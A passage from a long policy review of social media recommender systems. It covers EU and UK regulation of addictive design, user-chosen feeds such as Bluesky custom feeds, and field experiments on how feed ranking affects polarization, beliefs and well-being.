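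Much of the proposal covers design for everyone under 18. According to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act*, the Act would bar services from using designs that "encourage compulsive or excessive use" by minors. It would restrict or ban autoplay and infinite scroll without breaks, certain notifications, and "streaks" that reward daily use. The Brussels Times also lists a ban on feeds based on profiling, and a right for minors to adjust and reset their recommendations. The National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* refers to "default settings for recommender systems", so users may have some room to change them.

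The largest platforms would have to show in advance how they will comply, and fast-track investigations of suspected breaches would have to finish within 90 days. These provisions address delays under the existing law. But the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, still have to agree on a text, and Mondaq expects this could take a year or more.

The age limit departs from the product-safety model because it keeps children away from the product instead of making it safer. During the debate over such limits in February, Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International told Computer Weekly that governments also had a duty to protect children's right to take part in the digital world and should concentrate on "toxic design". The proposal tries to address design as well as set an age limit.

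Britain's approach relies more on rules about content. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, and its rules for protecting children took effect on 25 July 2025. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues DSA Guidance On Protecting Children Online* describes Ofcom's guidance as very detailed. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them and keep a written record. Under Ofcom's code, a service whose recommender system carries a medium or high risk should keep pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. It should also exclude or demote some other material, such as violent content and bullying. Large services should also let children signal that they don't want to see a recommended post, and act on the signal.

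Most of these measures are exposure standards, so a company can check a sample of children's feeds against them. They work best when a single post is clearly harmful. The rabbit holes in the Commission's case are harder to catch this way, because a video about loneliness that is harmless or even helpful on its own may do harm as one of 50 in a row. A rule about repetition would need a numerical limit, such as a maximum share of a feed for any one sensitive topic.

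American courts can hold companies liable for harmful design without a special law on feeds. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026 rested on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Duffy reports that two US juries found in 2026 that Meta had harmed young users, in cases about many of the features the Commission is investigating. An academic quoted by Stokel-Walker points out that TikTok settled the lawsuit against it.

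A jury acts only after someone has been hurt. It decides the case in front of it, and an appeal court can overturn its verdict. Lawsuits can still lead to general rules, such as the two-hour default limit for teenagers in Meta's settlement with US states.

### How much harm is too much

The Digital Services Act sets no measurable standard for feeds comparable to a maximum stopping distance for brakes. In its announcements, the Commission treats night-time use and frequent opening of an app as warning signs, but doesn't specify how much of either would be a breach. Article 35 doesn't give a numerical threshold for "effective" either. If TikTok adopted Allcott and colleagues' tool and its users spent 16% less time on the app, the company still couldn't tell from the Act whether it had done enough.

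The courts have not yet set a threshold. In a 2025 case about Amazon, the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt the measurable criteria used in financial regulation, according to Julian Morgan's *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Morgan also thinks the findings against Meta are on "shaky ground" because a public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to know in advance what it had to do, and nobody could have worked out from Articles 34 and 35 that autoplay must be off by default.

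Article 35 allows the Commission to publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation. Morgan argues that it should have done so for addictive design before accusing anyone. TikTok made a similar complaint in the advertising case, telling Euronews (2025) that guidance was arriving through preliminary findings instead of "clear, public guidelines". This criticism applies less to the findings about minors' accounts, because the Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors in 2025. However, the European Parliament has noted that those guidelines are not legally binding.

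The Commission answers that the Act regulates effects. In the February case, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that it "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". Legislators left the duties open so that they would still apply to new technology. Negligence law is similarly open, and juries apply it without a list of forbidden features. The companies also had some notice, since Recital 83 mentions behavioural addiction and a 2023 European Parliament resolution named infinite scroll and autoplay. This notice shows that they should have studied the risk, but it is weaker support for punishing them for not choosing a particular remedy.

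The KIDS Act would set one numerical limit, the hour a day for 13- and 14-year-olds. But it limits time rather than harm, and an hour of videos about extreme dieting may be worse for a child than two hours of drawing lessons.

People also agree less about harms than the comparison with brakes implies. Almost everyone wants to prevent eating disorders, but the Act also covers threats to democratic processes, and people on opposite sides of politics see different threats. Computer Weekly reports that the US House Judiciary Committee, in a report on "foreign censorship", has accused the Commission of pressing platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide. The Commission's 2026 cases mostly concern harms that people agree on, because they start with compulsive use and the safety of minors. The rabbit-hole case is more open to dispute, because a lonely teenager may value videos by other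 lonely people.

### What makes a design addictive

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out that the term "addictive design" does not appear in the Digital Services Act, and Isola writes that the term still lacks a precise definition. Isola proposes looking at the service as a whole. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the natural points at which people stop, notifications bring them back, and the recommender system learns what each person finds rewarding. People don't know when the next good video will come, so they keep scrolling, much as gamblers keep playing a slot machine.

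This explains how the features work together, but it doesn't distinguish a harmful feed from a good one, because a well-chosen feed will also reward people often and unpredictably. Allcott and colleagues' criterion, whether people would choose in advance to do without a feature, is more useful. A regulator could apply it to autoplay by offering a random group of users the chance to switch it off from the next day. If most accepted and were still glad a month later, that would be good evidence against the feature. The test would be less convincing for children, whose advance choices may also be poor.

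The evidence that ordinary use is harmful is weaker than the word "addictive" suggests. Allcott and colleagues found no significant effect on depression or anxiety when adults cut their use. That average could hide serious harm to a minority, though, and the experiment did not include children. Virkkunen has argued that minors are at greater risk because "they don't have the same tools" to resist compulsive behaviour. The case for protecting minors is therefore stronger than the case for changing everyone's feed, though the findings on addictive design cover adults too.

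In February, a senior Commission official said the TikTok case was setting the first global legal standard for addictive design, according to Vesti.bg's *ЕС нареди на TikTok да промени пристрастяващия си дизайн* (2026), which cites Politico. But the accusation against TikTok is unconfirmed, which makes it a weak basis for a standard. Freshfields reports that the Commission's review of consumer law found the existing rules on digital addiction neither clear nor effective enough. According to the DSA Observatory (2026), the risk duties also give consumers no concrete rights to use against a platform.

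The Commission has since proposed the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, both of which use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that no earlier EU legislative text had done so. If legislators pass the proposals, courts will have specific wording to interpret, but they will still need a threshold for "excessive use".

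### Something still has to order the feed

Removing a feed's objective leaves it with no way to order videos, whereas a car may still be complete without a dangerous part. In the invented scoring rule for dieting and cookery videos, viewing time supplied all the positive points. If TikTok dropped viewing time, the dieting video would score −3, but the cookery video and millions of others would tie at 0. The company would have to choose another way to rank them, which the prohibition would not specify.

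Defenders can reply that their view is meant to leave companies this freedom. TikTok could rank videos by how it predicts users would answer surveys, by approval from people who usually disagree, or by the choices users make in their settings. The law would rule out one objective and let companies compete using other objectives, which is less intrusive than choosing one for them.

The Commission has gone somewhat further than forbidding harms. Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission issues guidance for a safer online space for children* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines on minors ask platforms to put explicit feedback ahead of monitored behaviour. The November findings apply a similar idea to TikTok's feed for all users. In effect, the Commission wants platforms to give more weight to what people say they want than to what they watch. That may well be right, but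 it is the second view of a good recommender, and people who trust behaviour as a guide to what users want would not accept it as a neutral safety rule.

Changing the signal would not necessarily remove the harm either. Someone with an eating disorder may watch dieting videos to the end, and may also like them and follow the people who make them. A ranking based on likes and follows could then lead that person into the same rabbit hole.

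## The view that each user should choose the ranking

People want different things from a feed, and none of them is necessarily mistaken. A nurse coming off a night shift may want jokes and family photos, while her brother uses the same app to follow a war in the country where they grew up. Giving hard news more weight serves him at her expense, and giving it less does the reverse. Defenders of this view conclude that any single standard wrongs someone, however carefully experts design it. They would let each person choose among rankings that really differ.

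This view goes further than ranking by stated preference, where a company asks users questions and then decides how much the answers count. Here the user picks the ranking or picks somebody else to make it. This also spreads control over what people see among more hands. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the worry that governments can more easily suppress speech they dislike when a handful of companies curate what everyone sees.

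### Rankings made by outsiders

Researchers call services "middleware" when they sit between a platform and its users and take over jobs such as recommendation or moderation. The platform would still store the posts, but a civil rights organisation could rank them with racial justice in mind, and another provider could offer a version suitable for families. Users would choose a provider much as they choose a newspaper.

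The largest working example of user-chosen ranking is on Bluesky, which has let people publish "custom feeds" since 2023. *Paper Skygest* (2026), about a custom feed of academic research, explains that when someone opens a feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a program run by the feed's maker. The program returns a ranked list of posts, and Bluesky displays them. Bluesky places no constraints on the list. Users can pin several feeds and swipe between them. Outsiders can build these feeds because Bluesky runs on an open protocol, a published set of technical rules for exchanging data.

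Bluesky users have created many custom feeds, but most have few or no subscribers. In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 feeds, of which 49,069 had at least one subscriber. Among those, the median feed had 3 subscribers, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The researchers counted people who had "liked" a feed as subscribers, because Bluesky doesn't reveal who pins or views one, so these figures understate use. The feeds had 1.3 million likes in total. Even if each like came from a different person, that would be about 4% of the 33 million accounts the researchers found.

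Most custom feeds also typically just collect every post that contains a chosen keyword, which makes them closer to a hashtag search than to TikTok's recommender system. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and found that unpaid hobbyists keep the system running, often at their own expense. These creators don't have Bluesky's detailed data on how people interact with posts. Sharing it with them would help them personalise their feeds, but it would also give many more people access to users' data.

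Shared tools could reduce the cost of giving users this choice. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that members of the research project are building GreenEarth, open-source recommender software that people on Bluesky and related apps could use to create their own feeds.

Most large platforms don't let outsiders supply the ranking. In the European Union, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the biggest ones to give each of their recommender systems an option that doesn't use profiling, but the platform designs that option. It might be a chronological feed or a list of the most popular videos in a country. This helps people who want no personalisation, but someone who wants a personalised feed with a different aim still has only the platform's version.

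### Setting the values directly

Another approach keeps one ranking system but lets users adjust it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants moved sliders for different values and watched the posts change order. A simple version of such a system would work like this:

score = sum, over all values, of (slider setting × how strongly the post expresses that value)

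Suppose an appeal for a food bank scores 0.9 for caring and 0.1 for achievement, while a post about a marathon record scores the reverse. A user who gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of 0.2 sees the food bank first, because its total is 0.92 and the marathon's is 0.28. Someone with the opposite weights sees the marathon first.

The system uses a language model to label every post for every value. The researchers checked its labels against 4,503 posts that at least three people had labelled, and the model came closer to the consensus than individual annotators did. That is encouraging, but an average can hide disagreement. If a user has an unusual idea of what counts as caring, the slider will still be based on the majority's idea.

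Independent tools of this kind usually run in the user's browser, so they can reorder only what the platform has already sent. If the platform sends no local news, for example, the user can't get any by adjusting a slider.

Users could also give instructions in ordinary language. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of requests, such as "show me more posts about PEPFAR" (an American programme against HIV), which users could edit later. Up and down buttons beside each request would let them correct a feed that had changed too much or too little. *PILOT* (2025) tests how much control people need by comparing three sets of controls on the same ranking system. The simplest set accepts only requests for more or less of something, and the fullest also explains the effects of each choice and keeps a history.

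### Interviewing people about the feed they want

Controls like these depend on people being able to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that many people can't do this without help. For example, someone who asks for funny posts may not have considered whether they want sarcasm.

The researchers recruited 400 Americans who used X and asked each to describe a feed they would like. They then randomly split the participants into two groups. In one group, a program built on the language model GPT-5 interviewed people about the feed's purpose, its topics and what makes a good post, then wrote a detailed description from their answers. People in the other group wrote a second description themselves, with instructions that covered similar points.

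For each person, the system built one feed from the original description and one from the new one, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. It removed irrelevant posts, then rated the rest from 0 to 1 for how well they fitted the description. Participants saw the two feeds side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

| Overall preference | After an interview | After written instructions |
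|---|---|---|
| New feed | 48% | 33% |
| Neither | 23% | 37% |
| Original feed | 29% | 28% |

People who were interviewed liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, compared with 50% in their original one, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. One participant asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. The resulting feed focused on northeast Ohio, and the participant preferred it.

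The gain is modest, since about half of those interviewed did not prefer the new feed. In an earlier pilot with 102 people, participants approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds and 60% in the originals, but they split almost evenly on the feeds as a whole, with 40% preferring the new one and 38% the old.

Participants' complaints suggest why better posts did not always make a better feed. Detailed descriptions could make a feed repetitive, or rule out so many posts that poor ones filled the gaps. One Star Wars fan found more about Star Wars in the original feed, because the extra preferences had diluted the main one. The program also rated posts one at a time, so it couldn't account for variety across the list. After the pilot, the researchers revised the interviewer's instructions and had participants rate how much each preference mattered. These changes may have helped in the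 larger study.

Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction in a single session and did not compare the new feeds with X's own. The study therefore shows that an interview helps people describe a feed, but not that they would be happier with that feed than with X's. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting. The researchers accept that people form some of their preferences during the conversation, which gives influence to whoever writes the interviewer's instructions.

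### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would give adults a narrower kind of choice. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that it would apply where a company intends a design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would. Users would then have a right to turn off four kinds of feature:

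- autoplay, and feeds that run on with no break
- notifications about anything other than what the user has done
- streaks, daily login bonuses and other rewards for coming back regularly
- features that imitate a personal relationship

This list does not include the ranking itself, so someone could turn off infinite scroll and still get a first page of posts that the platform picked to maximise engagement.

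The proposal doesn't define when use becomes excessive. National Law Review expects this to depend in practice on companies' own data, because a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent would struggle to argue that the effect was unforeseeable. A regulator would not have to show that the lack of a switch was likely to distort consumers' decisions. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions.

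The main dispute is about defaults. Before the law was published, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Hold line on digital fairness* that she expected it to turn addictive features off unless users asked for them. The published version leaves them on by default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered and rejected the stricter option, partly out of concern that it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, which wanted stronger rules.

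The Brussels Times reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the decision a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want addictive features off until users explicitly consent, and recommendations without personalisation by default. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission answered that many consumers want access to these features, and that "for adults, we want choice and transparency".

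Critics point out that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred to opt in. That is weak evidence of what the general public wants, since it leaves out everyone who opposed action. But Virkkunen's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because people who want autoplay could still switch it on. Someone who likes autoplay loses a few seconds finding the setting if it starts off, while someone who would rather not have it may lose hours before finding the setting if it starts on, or may never find it. This favours turning features off by default when they keep people online longer than they intended.

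Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules. Article 29 of the proposal is a partial safeguard. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, it would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, including through interface design. A regulator could use it against a company that hid the switch deep in its menus.

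### How to tell whether a choice is real

A measurable standard for this view would cover three things:

findability = share of a random sample of users who can find and change the setting within a minute

uptake = share of active users who have changed the setting and kept the change for a month

effect = 1 − (unwanted posts after the change ÷ unwanted posts expected without it)

Suppose 20 of every 100 videos in someone's feed are about dieting. The user asks for no more of them and then sees 12 in every 100, while similar accounts that made no request still see 20. The request reduced dieting videos by 1 − 12/20, or 40%. That would be enough if the company had promised fewer such videos, but not if it had promised none. The comparison accounts are needed because feeds change from week to week even when users request nothing.

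Outside auditors can test whether users can find a setting and whether it changes what they see, but measuring how many people use it usually requires the company's data, and the result is harder to interpret. If 4% of users have changed a setting, the other 96% may be content with the default or unaware that they can change it. The company could find out by showing the choice to a random group of users directly in their feeds. If 30% of that group picked a different ranking, the 4% figure would mostly reflect where the company had put the menu. A regulator would still need to decide how large a gap between the two figures to allow.

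### Most people keep the default

On the evidence so far, few people use the choices they have, as Meta found with its setting for hiding like counts. Zhou and colleagues add that setting up a feed and updating it as their interests change does not suit people who open an app to be entertained.

Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that addictive design follows predictably from business models built on engagement, and that companies have far more power and information than their users. Letting users switch off a feature changes neither the business model nor the imbalance. If enough people turn off autoplay, engineers have a reason to invent another feature that keeps people watching.

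Defenders can reply that choosing doesn't have to be laborious, since a user could pick a trusted organisation once and leave the details to it. Zhou and colleagues also mention a hybrid design in which the platform's recommender system does the large-scale personalisation and users make small adjustments. And an option that only 4% of people use may matter a great deal to them, just as wheelchair ramps matter to the people who need them.

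There is a good argument for letting users choose their ranking, but somebody still has to design the feed for those who never choose. A platform could make new users choose, with the options in random order, or set the default to whatever most people pick when asked. Both would reduce the company's influence, although it would still write the list of options. Most users at present make no choice, and for them defenders of this view need a standard from one of the other views.

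### One person's feed affects other people

Even a fully informed choice can harm someone who had no part in it. Prosocial Ranking Challenge describes two ways a ranking's effects spread: people who are less polarized share less polarizing material, and creators adapt their work to what the ranking rewards. Both can also work in the opposite direction. If many people choose a feed full of insults, their friends will see more insults, and creators will have more reason to produce them.

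Popowski and colleagues worry that some users would shut out all news, or see only sources that repeat the same false claims. They also describe a danger specific to open systems, where anyone could publish a feed that gathers posts from vulnerable people with small audiences and directs hostile strangers to them. They suggest a privacy setting that would let people browse and follow an account but stop programs from collecting its posts.

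Defenders can answer that people already choose newspapers and friends in ways that affect others, and that free societies seldom supervise those choices. They can also accept a legal minimum, such as a ban on feeds built for harassment, and leave other choices to users. A variety of rankings might also protect public debate. When Facebook changed its ranking weights in 2018, political parties across Europe rewrote their posts to suit that one formula. They would have had less reason to do so if their readers had been using fifty different ones. But if nearly all readers stay on the default, parties will keep writing for it.

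## Does changing the ranking change the outcomes people care about?

An outcome standard makes sense only if ranking changes the outcome by a detectable amount. Suppose a regulator told a company that its feed must not make people more hostile to their political opponents. If ranking had no effect on hostility, the company would pass or fail by luck. This requirement matters to people who want feeds to calm public life or to stop damaging users' health. It doesn't affect people who judge a feed by whether users come back to it, because they don't expect it to change anyone's politics or mood.

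Whether researchers can detect an effect depends on its size and on how many people they study. They usually measure effects in standard deviations (SD). For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in SD)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes 400 people in each group, while 0.1 SD takes 1,600 and 0.03 SD takes almost 18,000. Researchers need fewer if they survey the same people before and after the change, because earlier answers predict much of the variation in later ones.

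### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, let a team of academics change the feeds of consenting users. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the company could reject an experiment only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote.

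In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. One of their hypotheses, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, was that this would reduce polarization over political issues. According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), the chronological feed contained more posts from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences, and less uncivil content. It also contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Despite these changes, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

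In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether hearing mostly from their own side makes people more hostile. From 24 September to 23 December, they reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources in some users' feeds. They surveyed 23,377 American adults twice before the change and three times during it, and again found no effect on attitudes. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, had the same result.

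By the rule of thumb, a sample of 23,377 split into two equal groups could detect an effect of about 0.04 SD, so anything much larger would probably have shown up. These experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that any big change to a feed will change people's politics, at least within three months.

In 2024 *Science* published a challenge to the chronological-feed study, which had appeared in the same journal. The critics, who included the sociologist Anthony Paik, pointed out that Facebook had changed its ordinary feed during the experiment. From election day until early March 2021, users saw more news from trustworthy outlets relative to untrustworthy ones. The ordinary feed was the control condition, so for much of the study the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with a temporary version of the ordinary one.

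Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced the change but the researchers had not discussed it much, according to Courthouse News. The original team replied in a letter published with the criticism.

The criticism most weakens a finding about content. The original study reported that untrustworthy sources had a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, and the gap might have been smaller in an ordinary month. The finding on attitudes holds up better, because both groups lived through the same events and differed only in their feeds. But it applies only to the feed Facebook ran that autumn. If Facebook's usual feed is more harmful, the experiment may have understated the benefit of leaving it.

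### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments also took the usual ranking away from people who might already have used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about a quarter had started on the chronological feed.

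Among these 1,206 people, switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

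Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, the same index moved by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large as the other, so the difference isn't due to a lack of participants. Neither switch affected affective polarization or party loyalty.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts about 3% more likely, while it cut posts from news organisations by 58%. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and a follow lasts until the user undoes it. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting.

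This is why switching an algorithm off is a poor test of its effects. Someone who follows 50 accounts might add 10 activists after the algorithm recommends them. If she then moves to a chronological feed, she will still follow the activists, and they may post more than everyone else she follows. A researcher who compares her with a similar person still using the algorithm will find that both read many of the same authors, and may wrongly conclude that the algorithm never had an effect.

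The same mechanism could explain why the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in the Meta study, although nobody has tested this on Facebook. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform in one summer.

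In an outcome standard, the choice of outcome matters as much as the test. X's feed would have passed a test of affective polarization even though it changed people's views of a war. Whether a conservative shift is a harm depends on one's politics, but a regulator might reasonably worry that a company's ranking can cause one.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the amount of political hostility in participants' feeds. They used a language model to check each political post for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile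 and made up about a tenth of participants' normal feeds.

The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for a week. In one experiment, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, they added hostile posts that suited the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

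Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero, but the two results are more convincing together because the effects went in opposite directions, as predicted. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

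Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. They measured attitudes the day after the experiment, so the effect on attitudes may have faded soon afterwards. They also left out about a quarter of the people they screened, who had hardly any politics in their feeds and would presumably have been affected less.

### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

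- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
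- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to topics the user already saw.

In the table, an asterisk marks differences from the control group that are statistically significant at the 5% level. A negative number in the second column means less polarization.

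| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
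| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

The polarization index combines warmth towards each party with comfort about having friends in it. The pooled effect of 0.027 SD has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly double the estimate. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. That result on its own is significant only at the 10% level. Roughly half the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is not quite what most people mean by less hostility.

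The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. With that many, there is a fair chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and the polarization result would not be significant after a strict correction for this. But four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, and all five estimates show a reduction, so the result probably isn't due to luck.

The differences between the rankings are less certain because each group was too small to distinguish their effects. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to bridging as Ovadya and Thorburn describe it, had the smallest estimated effect. But it relied on a language model's predictions of approval instead of real votes, and the team did not systematically check those predictions. It also started a month later than the two rankings based on the classifier. The result is a reason not to assume that a bridging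 score will reduce hostility, but it doesn't show that the principle is wrong.

Time spent changed little, falling by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rising by 19 on X. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues conclude that companies can't assume their current rankings make the best possible trade-off between profit and the public good. X's ranking apparently didn't, at least for desktop users, since people seem to have spent more time on the platform with four of the five alternatives.

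Users' reports of their own experience got slightly worse. The survey asked whether in the past two weeks they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen anything "bad for the world". Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and news during an election can be depressing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds that it had no real chance to test the rankings on users and improve them beforehand. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but also the largest estimated decline in user experience, while the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarization by nearly as much with no significant decline in experience.

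Several outcomes did not change detectably, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't help people tell real headlines from altered ones, but the knowledge test had only five headlines in each survey, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

Many participants dropped out. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey and about 17,000 installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey. The last survey, in January, had 3,739 responses. People left the control group and the five ranking groups at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't cause the effect. But people who keep a research extension for months may differ from ordinary users. The sample also leaned Democratic and included only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop.

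### Norms, consensus and accuracy

Ranking may affect what people believe about others before it affects how they feel about them. This idea motivated the Bluesky experiment around the 2024 election, which William Brady led, according to Northwestern University. Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users.

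According to an independent summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement-based feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the chronological one after the election, and its users were about 5 points less accurate in judging what their peers considered acceptable. Surprisingly, people underestimated how much toxic political content others would tolerate, so correcting that mistake might not make anyone behave better.

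The diversified feed improved users' judgement of norms but did not significantly reduce animosity. Brady and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.2 SD, about seven times the pooled effect on polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so they would probably have missed an effect as small as the Challenge's.

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) looks at whether people agree and whether they are right. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes the method. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading three posts. The researchers chose the posts in five ways, including at random.

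Posts popular with a reader's own political side left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other way of selecting posts, although readers found these posts more insightful. Posts approved by both sides increased consensus in some cases. Accuracy improved only when the researchers chose posts by how much they were expected to improve the group's judgements. A company that wants its users to get along and be well informed may therefore need a separate term for each goal in its ranking score.

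The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) concludes that small changes to an algorithm can have large effects. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment in which people answered questions, read three posts and immediately answered the same questions again. The researchers report only partial support for their hypotheses about consensus and accuracy.

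### Well-being

The longest of these experiments found little sign that a better ranking makes adults feel better. Stray and colleagues asked people how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life. The pooled effect was −0.003 SD, with a confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in well-being when people switched X's algorithm on or off. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, on a scale of 100, in surveys shown in their feed. The difference had disappeared when the researchers later asked about the whole week.

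How long people use an app may affect their well-being more than the order of the posts does. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who cut their use by 39% improved by 0.09 SD on an overall index of well-being. That effect is still small, and the comparison with ranking is loose because the participants and questions were different.

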